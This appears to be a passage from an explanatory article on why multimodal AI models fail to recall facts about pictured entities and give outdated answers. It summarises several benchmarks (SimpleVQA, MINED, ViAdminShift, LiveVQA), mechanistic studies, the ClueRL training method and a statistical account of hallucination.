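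GPT-5.1 was the only one of the five models to make real use of low confidence values. In the main test, it declined to answer 16.3% of the questions and got 29.3% of the rest right. Its successor, GPT-5.2, declined only 5.4% and got 29.5% of the rest right, so nearly all of its higher score came from answering more questions. Zhou and colleagues suspect that models are trained on too few examples of admitted uncertainty and that later training favours assertive answers, a problem that text-only models share.

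### Recognizing a person but losing the fact

A naming test doesn't check whether a model can recall facts about what it names. *SimpleVQA* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore pairs each of its 2,025 questions with a simpler one about the same picture, to separate failures of recognition from failures of recall. The main question might be "In what year was the person in the image born?" and the simpler one "Who is the person in the image?"

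When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, the best of 18 multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 52.8% of the main questions correctly. The top score in a later results table from ByteDance Seed is 71.4%. As in WorldVQA, the questions are harder than average, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models got wrong.

The paired questions still can't show whether the model lacks the fact or has it but fails to retrieve it. To find out, a tester has to supply the name. Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, did this with pictures of well-known people, landmarks, paintings and logos. They first asked each model to name the subject and kept only the pictures it got right. They then compared its answers to questions such as "Who is the spouse of the subject of this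 image?" with its answers to the same questions in text, where the name replaced the picture.

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 45.3% of the questions correctly when given the subject's name and 27.6% when given a picture. The drop was 12 points for the larger LLaVA-1.6-34B and 4 for Qwen2-VL. One common mistake was to answer a question about the subject's spouse, parent or child with the subject's own name. The model had identified the person but did not go on to name the relative.

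### How a text model finds a fact

In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation based on how text models retrieve facts. A language backbone is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. To produce the next token, the model works through the layers once, from first to last.

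Consider the question of which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. When the question contains the name, earlier research suggests that a text model answers it in roughly three steps:

1. The words of the name enter the first layer as ordinary word vectors.
2. In the early layers, the MLPs add associated facts to the vectors at the position of the name, including the fact that the glacier is in Argentina.
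3. In the middle and late layers, the relevant fact moves to the end of the question, where the model writes its answer.

When a photograph replaces the name, the first layer receives patch vectors instead of word vectors. In three LLaVA models, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds was only 0.06 to 0.08, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are unrelated. The early MLPs learned to respond to names, so they add little useful information to patch vectors. The model identifies the glacier only in the middle layers, after the layers that normally supply the facts, and it can't return to those earlier layers while producing the same token.

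This account also explains why some multimodal models don't have the problem. If a model has trained on enough images to represent a picture of the glacier in its first few layers much as it represents the glacier's name, the early MLPs can supply the same facts for both.

### Which models lose facts

Venhoff and colleagues tested 14 models with pictures from Wikipedia and questions that GPT-4.1 had written about them. They first asked each model to name what the picture showed, and discarded the picture if the name was wrong. They continued until each model had answered 1,000 questions about things it had recognized. For comparison, they gave the same questions, with the name in the text, to the text model that each multimodal model was built from. Native models have no separate text model, so the researchers compared each one with itself.

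Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture. The table shows six of the 14. Its last two columns come from a second run, in which the models wrote a few sentences of reasoning before answering.

| Model | From the name | From the picture | From the name, with reasoning | From the picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
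| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Scores in different rows are not directly comparable, because each model answered questions only about the pictures it had recognized. Within a row, a gap of two or three points could be due to chance. The losses in the LLaVA and Pixtral models are much too large to be due to chance, and the Pixtral-Large result shows that model size alone does not prevent them.

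LLaVA-MORE-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B are both adapter models, so the adapter design can't be the whole cause. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the amount of training on images and text together, which was more than 4 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5-VL. That training may also have taught the model facts that its original text model lacked, which could hide some loss. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also showed little loss, scoring 28% from pictures while its text model scored 30% from names.

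The researchers also examined the pictures they had to discard, which made up about 24% of all the examples for Pixtral-12B. In a sample of 100 discarded pictures, the model's answer was often too vague, such as the county instead of the town, or a different wording of the right name. Sometimes the model confused two similar things, such as the ocean liners SS Monterey and RMS Mauretania. It rarely named something unrelated.

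### Testing the explanation

To find out which layers matter for recall, Venhoff and colleagues took questions that a model answered correctly and added random noise to the vectors of the name or the picture. For each part of each layer, they then estimated how much its undisturbed output would help to restore the original answer:

a = | Σ_d G_d · (H_d^clean − H_d^noisy) |

H is the part's output for one token, and d runs over the numbers in that output. G measures how strongly a small change in each number affects the gap between the noisy and undisturbed predictions. A high value of *a* means the answer depends on that part.

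The text models relied mainly on the early layers at the name and the middle-to-late layers at the end of the question. When the question came with a picture, the three LLaVA models relied mainly on the second of these. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lose little or no accuracy with pictures, relied on both, whether they were given a picture or a name.

To supply the missing step, the researchers chose questions that a LLaVA model got wrong from the picture and its text model got right from the name. They recorded the output of the text model's early MLPs at the name and copied it into the early layers of the LLaVA model while it processed the picture. This corrected an average of 35% of the answers. Copying the same output to random positions corrected 16%, so some of the benefit did not depend on where the output was inserted. The 35% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers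 report the range of layers that worked best for each model.

Early MLP output therefore accounts for part of the loss, but about two-thirds of the errors remained after the researchers inserted output from the original text models. That output may not have fitted the LLaVA models well, because training on images had changed their backbones. The researchers also had to estimate where to insert it, because no position in a sequence of image patches corresponds exactly to a name.

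In a third test, the researchers examined at which layer a model identifies what is in a picture. They trained a probe on each layer to predict which of 50 categories from ImageNet, a standard image collection, the picture belonged to. In the LLaVA models, the probes did badly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well in every layer. The probes were trained on the vectors of the question's words, so they show when information about what is in the picture reaches those vectors. The vectors of the image patches may contain it earlier.

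That difference helps explain an awkward result from Cohen and colleagues. They froze the image vectors of two LLaVA-MORE models at one of the first few layers, so that later layers could read them but not develop them further. The models could still name some of the pictured things. These early-identified cases lost 18.2 and 18.3 points, against 15.4 and 17.0 for the rest, though they should have lost less if late identification caused the loss of facts. The researchers suggest that the identity was already available in the image vectors but did not reach the words of the question until the middle layers.

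Another of their experiments supports this. While LLaVA-1.5-7B was processing one picture, such as a photograph of LeBron James, they replaced that picture's image vectors with those from another, such as the Spotify logo. When they made the switch at layer 14 or earlier, the model always named the subject of the second picture. Even when the first picture's vectors had been available for more than a dozen layers, they had no lasting effect on the answer.

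The two groups differ on why lateness does harm. Cohen and colleagues thought that too few layers remained to recall the fact. Venhoff and colleagues think the main problem is that the useful layers have already passed, and that the number remaining matters less. The patching test favours the second view, because supplying early-layer output helped without any change to the model's depth. The smaller loss in LLaVA-1.6-34B fits either view, because that model differs from the 7B version in training as well as in depth.

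### Writing the name down

Both explanations predict that a model will do better if it writes the name before answering. Once "Perito Moreno Glacier" is part of the text, it passes through the early layers like any other name, and the model can retrieve the fact in the usual way. Venhoff and colleagues tested this by asking the models to describe the picture and identify what it showed before answering.

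With reasoning, Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%, one point behind its text model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points, and GPT-4o closed its gap. The text models also improved with reasoning, usually by 1 to 7 points, so part of the gain is not specific to pictures. Among the LLaVA models, the gain grew with size. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 9 points, while LLaVA-1.5-7B lost one because its reasoning often produced badly structured answers.

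Most of the models in these experiments date from 2023 to early 2025 and answered at once unless the researchers asked them to reason. Models that reason at length before answering have since become standard. The late arrival of the name therefore better explains the failures of older models, and of current models used without reasoning, than those of models that first write thousands of words about a picture.

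### Most remaining errors are wrong names

In the tests of four recent reasoning models described earlier, Min and colleagues traced 76.3% of wrong answers to the model misidentifying what was pictured. Supplying the name corrected 84.9% of those answers. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B.

This is consistent with the loss of facts that Venhoff and colleagues found, because their test discards every picture that a model misidentifies. Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 pictures. It misidentifies 400 of them and gets 380 of those questions wrong. It recognizes the other 600 and gets 120 wrong. Misidentification then accounts for 380 of 500 errors, or 76%. A test restricted to the 600 recognized pictures gives an accuracy of 80%. If the model would reach 90% when given names instead of those pictures, then starting from pictures lowers its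 accuracy by 10 points even when it recognizes them. Misidentification can thus cause most errors in a model that also has trouble recalling facts from pictures it recognizes.

Reasoning probably helps reconcile the two results. When a model recognizes a person correctly, reasoning lets it write out the name, which removes much of the recall problem, but a model that misidentifies the person still recalls facts about the wrong one. For the same reason, editing a stored fact about Messi does not help a model that mistakes him for someone else.

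However, Min and colleagues got the 84.9% figure by replacing the image with the name, which removes both the need to recognize anything and the need to recall a fact from a picture. The model might still have answered some of those questions wrong even if it had recognized the picture unaided.

A model also doesn't always need the exact name of what a picture shows to answer a question about it. On the same 1,257 pictures, Qwen3.5-9B gave the right name 41.6% of the time but answered 55.9% of the factual questions correctly. Part of this gap may come from stricter grading of names. The question can also narrow down the answer, and a model may identify the subject roughly but not exactly. For example, a model that places a painting in the right century could sometimes name the right king without being able to give the painting's title.

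### Details that bring a name to mind

A model may fail to name something because it never learned what the thing looks like, or because it overlooks a detail that would help it recall what it knows. Min and colleagues call such a detail an *entity-recall clue*. In a painting of two bearded men, a pair of keys suggests that one is Saint Peter. In an aerial photograph of a university, a white domed stadium identifies the campus as Syracuse. Models gave the wrong names when their reasoning described these scenes only in general terms.

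To test the effect of clues, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol propose some for each picture. Another model, GPT-6 Luna, removed clues that were not visible in the picture or that gave away the answer. Luna also had to be able to name the entity from each remaining clue without seeing the picture. The researchers then chose questions that a model answered correctly in some of eight attempts but not all, so the model must have had the necessary knowledge. They took a failed attempt, inserted a sentence just before the first wrong name and let the model continue.

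Inserting a clue raised the share of correct names by 13.3 points compared with inserting nothing, while a general description of the picture raised it by only 2.1 points. After the model had written a wrong name, a clue still added 7.2 points, but a description did not help. The comparison is somewhat biased towards clues, because the filter had kept only details from which another model could work out the answer in words. The results show that a clue helps once it is in the reasoning, but a model working alone still has to find one.

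The researchers therefore trained two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to look for clues. Their method, ClueRL, builds on a standard form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model makes eight attempts at a question, and each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 for the right name or 0 for a wrong one. Its *advantage* measures how it compares with the group:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

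Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those of attempts with a negative one less likely. ClueRL calculates a second advantage, Âᵢᶜ, in the same way from a reward for mentioning a clue, and adds it only to the tokens that state the clue:

Aᵢ,ₜ = Âᵢ + λ · (L̄ / |Sᵢ|) · Âᵢᶜ

|Sᵢ| is the number of tokens that state the clue and L̄ is the average length of an attempt, so a short clue still gets a strong signal. The constant λ sets its weight. All other tokens keep the ordinary advantage Âᵢ. An attempt that mentions the keys but ends with the wrong saint can therefore earn credit for the keys and a penalty for the name.

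The researchers compared ClueRL with ordinary GRPO on the same training questions. Each score in the table is an average over three benchmarks.

| Task and training | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Naming, before training | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Naming, GRPO | 33.8% | 36.8% |
| Naming, ClueRL | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| Factual questions, before training | 43.7% | 50.3% |
| Factual questions, GRPO | 45.1% | 51.0% |
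| Factual questions, ClueRL | 45.7% | 51.9% |

ClueRL improved naming by about two points, and ordinary GRPO achieved more than half of that gain. The improvement carried over to factual questions, although the models were trained only on naming. None of the test entities appeared in the training pictures, so the models can't have just memorized them. The models also became more consistent. Qwen3.5-9B named 693 of 2,264 pictured entities correctly in all eight attempts before training, and 794 afterwards.

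The gain is much smaller than the 13.3 points from inserted clues, for at least two reasons. The insertion test used only questions that the model sometimes answered correctly, whereas the benchmarks include many that it may never get right. The researchers also found a usable clue in the picture for only 30.4% of the English questions in WorldVQA. ClueRL raised accuracy on those questions by 2.3 points in both models. Accuracy also rose by 1.0 and 1.5 points on the questions without a clue, perhaps because the models had learned to inspect pictures more closely in general.

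Zhou and colleagues recommend more varied training data, which would teach models names they don't yet know. Min and colleagues consider their own method complementary because it helps a model use what it has already learned. Judging by the results so far, better use of existing knowledge fixes only a small share of failures in models of this size. Qwen3.5-9B named 20.5% of the things in the English part of WorldVQA before ClueRL and 22.3% after.

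A model that looks for clues can also invent them, and ClueRL has no explicit safeguard against this. In one test picture, Qwen3.5-9B without ClueRL training mistook the Dead Sea for the Sea of Galilee because it judged the lake by its shape and took the evaporation ponds at the southern end for a channel. The version trained with ClueRL identified the ponds and named the lake correctly. If it had imagined such ponds in a picture of another lake, the same reasoning would have led it to name that lake the Dead Sea.

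## Why do answers about pictures go out of date?

A model can recognize Lionel Messi in a photograph but name a club he has since left. Some causes of such outdated answers lie in the training data, and others in how the user words the question.

### Changed facts and new entities

*MMKU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for updating multimodal models, separates outdated information from knowledge gaps. Information is outdated when the model has learned about the person or thing in the picture but a fact about them has since changed, such as which club Messi plays for. A knowledge gap arises when the person or thing, such as a phone that went on sale last month, was missing from the training data. MMEVOKE, another benchmark, collects new entities of this kind.

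A knowledge gap, such as the new phone, can't produce a stale answer, because no answer about the phone was ever correct. The model's best reply is that it doesn't recognize the phone. If it names last year's phone instead, that is a hallucination, even though the passage of time caused it. The model also has to learn the phone's appearance, its name and every fact about it, whereas it needs only one new fact about Messi.

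News photographs often show a person who appears in the model's training data at an event that happened after the training cutoff. If a picture shows a well-known president at a new summit, for example, the model may name the president correctly but place the scene at an earlier summit.

### Stated cutoffs

Training fixes a model's weights, and later events do not change them. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a training cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a newer copy of the page lists the same month for Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists April 30, 2026 for that model. In early December 2026, even the models with the latest cutoff have learned little or nothing about the past five months.

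A model with a single stated cutoff date can have much older knowledge of some subjects than of others. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025 in some domains. A user who photographs a politician and a new car could get an answer based on knowledge from 2026 about one and from early 2025 about the other.

Some developers also separate the end of the training data from the end of reliable knowledge. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists both dates, which are both June 2026 for this model. The distinction matters because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A transfer in the month before the cutoff has had much less time to appear in articles and captions than one from three years earlier. *LLMLagBench* (2025) says that a model's actual cutoff is hard to determine even when the developer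 declares one.

### Older facts outnumber newer ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model's training data ends in late 2023 and contains 1,200 statements about which club Messi "currently" plays for. Of these, 900 name Barcelona, 240 Paris Saint-Germain and 60 Inter Miami. Nearly all were true when written. Training pushes the model to match its next-word probabilities to the data, so on these counts alone it would give Barcelona a probability of 75%, Paris Saint-Germain 20% and Inter Miami 5%.

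Now suppose that 70 of the statements are dated autumn 2023, and 56 of those name Inter Miami. The other 14 come from reposted old pages. If the question includes that date, the probability of Inter Miami rises to 56/70, or 80%. The newer fact was already in the data, but the undated question did not single it out. Real models do not follow counts this closely, because they also use the surrounding text and later training changes which answers they are likely to give.

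Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, found evidence of this imbalance in text models from 2024 and earlier. They defined a model's *effective cutoff* for a source, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that best matches what the model has learned. To find it, they collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then calculated the model's *perplexity* on each version:

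perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is low when the text is easy for the model to predict. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff.

For RedPajama, an open model, that month was in mid-2019, although its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in the data was from earlier versions. Much of it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, whose 2023 snapshots still contain many pages with text from as far back as 2016. Filters meant to remove duplicates missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbering.

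A comparison of two versions of another model, Pythia, suggests that the number of copies in the training data matters. The usual training data deliberately includes the March 2020 Wikipedia three times, and the model's perplexity dropped sharply at that month. In the version trained without the repeats, the sharp drop disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. By contrast, the models that Cheng and colleagues tested on New York Times articles had effective cutoffs that matched their stated ones. News articles usually don't change after publication, so the training data contains fewer old versions of them.

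Newer models can also be less accurate on recent facts. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on medical guidelines and found that accuracy declined as the guidelines became more recent. The cutoff alone did not explain the decline. Sparse training data on recent changes could explain it, although the newer guidelines may also be harder.

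### An image encoder with its own date

A multimodal model's knowledge of what things look like can have a different cutoff from the knowledge it learned from text. LLaVA-1.5, for example, combines a CLIP vision encoder that OpenAI released in 2021 with a language model from 2023. Unless later training updates the encoder, it reflects only the pictures it was originally trained on.

This hardly matters for the Messi question, since his face has changed little and the backbone can learn the name of his new club from text. It matters more for a redesigned logo or a new car that closely resembles its predecessor. An encoder that never learned to tell the two cars apart may produce nearly the same vectors for both. TiC-CLIP, a study of encoders trained on data from different years, found that older encoders lose accuracy on newer images.

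Many developers now train the encoder and the backbone together on new pictures, which should reduce the problem but doesn't remove the imbalance between old and new pictures. When Messi joined Inter Miami, the web had nearly two decades of captioned photographs of him in a Barcelona shirt and very few of him in Inter Miami's pink one.

### A benchmark of changing facts

MINED, the benchmark behind the Messi question, tests this by asking models about facts that change. Jiang and colleagues took the facts from Wikipedia, covering countries, companies, universities, organizations, sport and competitions. Each record contains a subject, its type, a property and a dated list of values. For Messi these are his name, "footballer", "plays for" and his clubs with the dates he joined and left. The researchers removed any subject that ten of the 15 models could not name from its picture, so the test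 favours well-known people and things.

They used these records and 450 images to make 2,104 samples for 11 tasks. The table shows the scores of three models out of 100.

| What the question asks about | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The present ("currently") | 18.3 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| A period ("between 2023 and 2024") | 16.9 | 37.9 | 56.4 |
| A date ("on 1 January 2024") | 41.7 | 80.9 | 85.0 |
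| A past date, with up-to-date text attached | 40.0 | 78.1 | 83.1 |
| The current date, with outdated text attached | 34.0 | 77.5 | 84.3 |
| A date before the first record | 99.6 | 65.2 | 80.3 |
| A date after the last record ("in 2075") | 99.8 | 91.3 | 97.1 |
| A period named by another event | 4.0 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| The order of two past facts | 38.9 | 15.7 | 38.5 |
| A fact that held a given time after another | 25.0 | 59.6 | 76.5 |
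| Yes or no, after a message that the last answer was wrong | 16.9 | 17.6 | 39.6 |
| Average | 39.6 | 51.8 | 63.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average of the 15 models, 63.07, and LLaVA-1.5 the worst, 15.85. The average is a poor measure of how up to date a model is, because it includes two tasks about dates outside the record. The correct response there is to decline, so a model that declined nearly everything would do very well on them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored almost 100 on both but only 18.3 on questions about the present. GPT-4.1 scored highest on those questions, with 37.6, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came fourth.

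Some of the other low scores may come from the test itself. A question about the order of two facts has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50, but GPT-4.1 scored 15.7. Jiang and colleagues suggest that large models overthink the question. Its confusing wording may also lower the score. The task that identifies a period by another event, such as "when Jeff Bezos was CEO of Amazon", is hard because the model must recall that he held the post from 1994 to 2021 before it can find Messi's club in those years.

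The models did best on organizations, companies and national leaders, and worst on athletes and champions. The researchers attribute this gap to wider public coverage of the first group. Champions also change every season, which leaves more outdated answers that a model could give.

When the stronger models missed the current answer, they usually gave an old one. On questions containing the word "currently", 53.5% of GPT-4.1's answers were outdated and 18.4% were irrelevant. For ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Vision, 64.3% were outdated and 14.1% were irrelevant. The much older LLaVA-1.5 gave more irrelevant answers (57.7%) than outdated ones (27.5%). So as models learned more facts, outdated answers replaced answers that were never true.

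The exact shares may not be reliable. A result counted as current if any of the four variants of a question produced the current answer, so the share of current results should be at least as high as the average score across the variants. For GPT-4.1, however, the share is 28.0% and the average score is 37.6, which Jiang and colleagues do not explain. Seed-1.6-Vision has the same problem, with a share of 21.6% and an average score of 37.2.

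A user usually can't tell from the wording whether a model's wrong answer is outdated or made up. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues asked six text models who held various positions (*The Geometry of Forgetting*, 2026). Llama 2, whose training data ends in September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Tuchel had left the club in December 2020, so the answer was already out of date at the cutoff. For the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva, the same model named a man who does not appear in the record of its coaches.

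The researchers then tried to detect which facts had changed since training. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a changed fact above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. Methods that rely on signs of uncertainty or error scored 0.49 to 0.57, while a probe trained for this purpose on the models' internal vectors scored 0.83 to 0.95. The models therefore express no more doubt in a stale answer than in a correct one, even though their internal vectors contain a usable signal that the fact has changed.

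### "Now" without a date

Without today's date, a model can only guess how much time has passed since its training. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 34.3 on MINED when questions use the word "currently" and 85.0 when they include a date. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the date, because some of the dated questions are about older facts, while a question with "currently" always requires the newest fact, which may have changed after the model's cutoff.

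Another task in the benchmark gives a fairer comparison. It asks about the current date explicitly and attaches an outdated text. With that text, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.3 and GPT-4.1 scored 77.5. The published error shares imply that GPT-4.1 would score about 78.4 without it. If the newest facts were missing from the weights, these scores should have been close to the ones for "currently". The explicit date therefore probably accounts for most of the gap. Some doubt remains because the two tasks use different samples (181 and 255) and Jiang and colleagues do not state which dates they treated as current.

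The text-only study of office-holders mentioned earlier supports this explanation. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, searched 8,746 changes of office-holder for cases that meet two conditions, where q is the question and c is a phrase such as "As of 2024":

P(old | q) > P(new | q)

P(new | q, c) ≫ P(old | q, c)

The model prefers the old name when the question has no date and strongly prefers the new one when it does.

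To check that the newer name was in the weights, the researchers ran a model on the dated question, copied the internal vector at the question's last token, and inserted it into the same layer while the model processed the undated question. At the most effective layer, this switched the preferred answer to the newer name in 72 to 85% of these cases. Hossain and colleagues suggest that models default to older facts because they encounter them more often in training, but they did not test this directly.

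The effect can be much larger in current models. *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on a July 1, 2025 reform that merged Vietnam's 63 provinces into 34. The main questions gave an old address and asked which province it is in. At least 20 models knew about the reform, meaning that they gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of the 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Starting the question with "as of" and a recent month brought six models to 100%.

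These figures are far higher than the 4.1 to 10.3% that Hossain and colleagues found, partly because the reform was recent and replaced a map that had been in use for years. Using the old address in the question also encourages an answer based on the old map. When the question used the new name of a ward (a local district) instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 mostly gave the new province first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, so the wording does not explain its errors.

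A photograph could have a similar effect to the old address. If Messi is wearing a Paris Saint-Germain shirt, the shirt is a cue for a former club, even when the question includes the word "now". MINED does not control for such details.

### Telling the model today's date

If a missing date is the problem, a chatbot's operator could put today's date in the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. In *ViAdminShift*, this helped one open model, Muse Glimmer 30B. With today's date, which its standard template includes, the model gave the new province for 55% of old addresses. Without the date, this fell to 9%. With a date from before the reform, 99% of its answers named only the old province.

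A model can have today's date and still not apply it to the question. With reasoning turned off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100% of their answers. With reasoning turned on, GPT-6 and Kimi K3 still did so in 70 to 78%. When the question began with "as of" and the date, seven of the eight models tested with reasoning never gave only the old province. The researchers suggest that models treat a date in the system prompt as the present and a date in the question as the period to answer for.

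Giving models a tool for looking up the date did not solve the problem either. The researchers tested this on six models with reasoning turned off. Five never used the tool, and GPT-6 Luna used it for 29% of the questions but answered with the old province each time. *LLMLagBench* describes a similar weakness in models with web search, which may fail to recognize that a question depends on the date.

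Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 gave only the new province in about half their answers without any date. The seven earlier Claude models that knew about the reform did so in at most 10% of theirs, so the newest ones may be improving. *ViAdminShift* uses only text and covers a single event, so its rates may not carry over to questions about pictures.

### Outdated text in the prompt

A model can also repeat an old fact from a document that comes with the question. In MINED, attaching an outdated text made Qwen2-VL-7B give the text's answer 65 percentage points more often. The published shares imply that the model's correct answers fell by only about 15 points, from 26% to 11%. The other 50 points of the increase came, on net, from questions it would have got wrong anyway.

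A model with no answer of its own is more likely to repeat one it is given, which helps explain why stronger models are harder to mislead. When shown text with an outdated answer, GPT-4.1 gave that answer only 4.6 percentage points more often than without the text, and its accuracy fell by about one point. The share of such answers rose from 8.0% to 12.2% for the large Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and from 12.5% to 57.5% for LLaVA-NeXT, a small model from early 2024.

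The smaller models also made the opposite mistake. When a question was about a past date and the attached text described the present, Qwen2-VL-7B gave the present-day answer 64.7% of the time. It followed the text whether or not the dates matched, so its errors are not evidence of a particular bias toward old information.

*ViAdminShift* found the same divide with newer text models, which were given one passage from before the reform and one from after it. Seven small models that did not know about the reform gave outdated answers 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 5% for five models that knew about it. Labelling each passage with its date helped the small models by at most 4 points. The models that knew about the reform were also mostly larger or from other developers, which may partly explain why they did better.

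### Recent news photographs

MINED's subjects are mostly familiar, so it tests changed facts. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) covers new events. It introduces LiveVQA, a collection of 107,143 questions built from news articles, YouTube videos and scientific papers that appeared between April 2024 and May 2025. The test set has 1,500 images, each with two questions. The easier one asks what the picture shows, such as the person, place or event. The harder one asks for something the model has to work out from the wider story, such as the reason for an event.

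Without search, 12 models correctly answered between 12.4% and 28.0% of the easier questions about news pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, just ahead of GPT-4.1, which scored 27.0%. No model got more than 5.8% of the harder questions right.

Accuracy depended heavily on the kind of subject. GPT-4.1 correctly named 50.7% of the organizations but only 15.2% of the events. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 46.4% of the people and 10.2% of the events. These gaps would make sense if most of the people and organizations were already well known and the events were new. GPT-4.1 named only 6.3% of the people, probably because it often refuses to identify faces.

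These low scores do not measure the effect of newness alone. The researchers removed questions that at least two of four models could answer, and those four included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. They also did not test the models on older news pictures of similar difficulty. Gemini's stated cutoff is January 2025 and GPT-4.1's is June 2024, so Gemini had seven more months of news to learn from, yet it scored only one point higher. This rough comparison suggests that either Gemini learned little from those months or much of the difficulty had nothing to do with dates.

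Models differed widely in how often they declined to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Across all the sources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 64.2% of the questions and got 21.6% wrong. Gemma 3 27B declined only 24.0% and got 63.6% wrong, although the two models gave similar numbers of correct answers. When they did answer, all the models stated more confidence than their accuracy justified.

Access to current information helped only when the model could search with the picture. With text search alone, GPT-4.1's score on the easier news questions fell from 27.0% to 25.0%, because a question like "Who is this?" contains no name to look up. With a tool that could also search for images, its score rose from 27.0% to 42.0% on the easier questions and from 5.2% to 27.2% on the harder ones.

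## How do these errors differ from those of text-only models?

Multimodal models generate text with the same kind of network as text-only models, trained in much the same way, so both produce made-up facts and outdated answers. Multimodal models also make errors that arise from the image.

### Why text models make things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, argue that such errors follow from ordinary statistics and would occur even if the training data contained no false statements.

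Their argument compares generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can do the second task too, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. A model that can't separate true birthdays from false ones in this way will also generate false ones. The main result puts a lower limit on how often that happens:

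err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, counting only plausible ones.
- err_iiv is the share of statements the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") in a test that is half valid statements and half random errors. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
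- δ measures poor calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the language it learned from.

The main training run tends to make δ small, because if the model gave this group of statements too much or too little total probability, rescaling the group's probability would reduce the training error.

Suppose a language consists of one birthday statement for each of 100 people, all equally common, and the training data includes 80 of them. With 365 possible dates, there are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones. A well-calibrated model gives each of the 80 statements it has learned a probability of 1%. It spreads the remaining 20% evenly over the 7,300 possible statements about the other 20 people. Each of these gets a probability of 0.00002740, just below the threshold of 1/36,400, or 0.00002747.

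The model therefore rejects every false statement, but also the 20 true ones it never learned. Those are 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. Here δ is 0 and |V|/|E| is 0.3%, so the error rate must be at least 2 × 10% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" about the 20 people, but then it would no longer match the language it was trained on.

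### Facts that appear only once

Nobody has a list of the facts that are missing from a real model's training data. Kalai and colleagues therefore estimate their share from the facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people whose birthdays appear only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the sample doesn't contain. A *base model*, which has been through only the main training run, should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact limit, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

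err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term shrinks slowly as N grows, so if sr is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

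This result applies only to arbitrary facts, which a model cannot infer from a pattern. Models make fewer such errors on facts that are repeated often in training, so they rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong.

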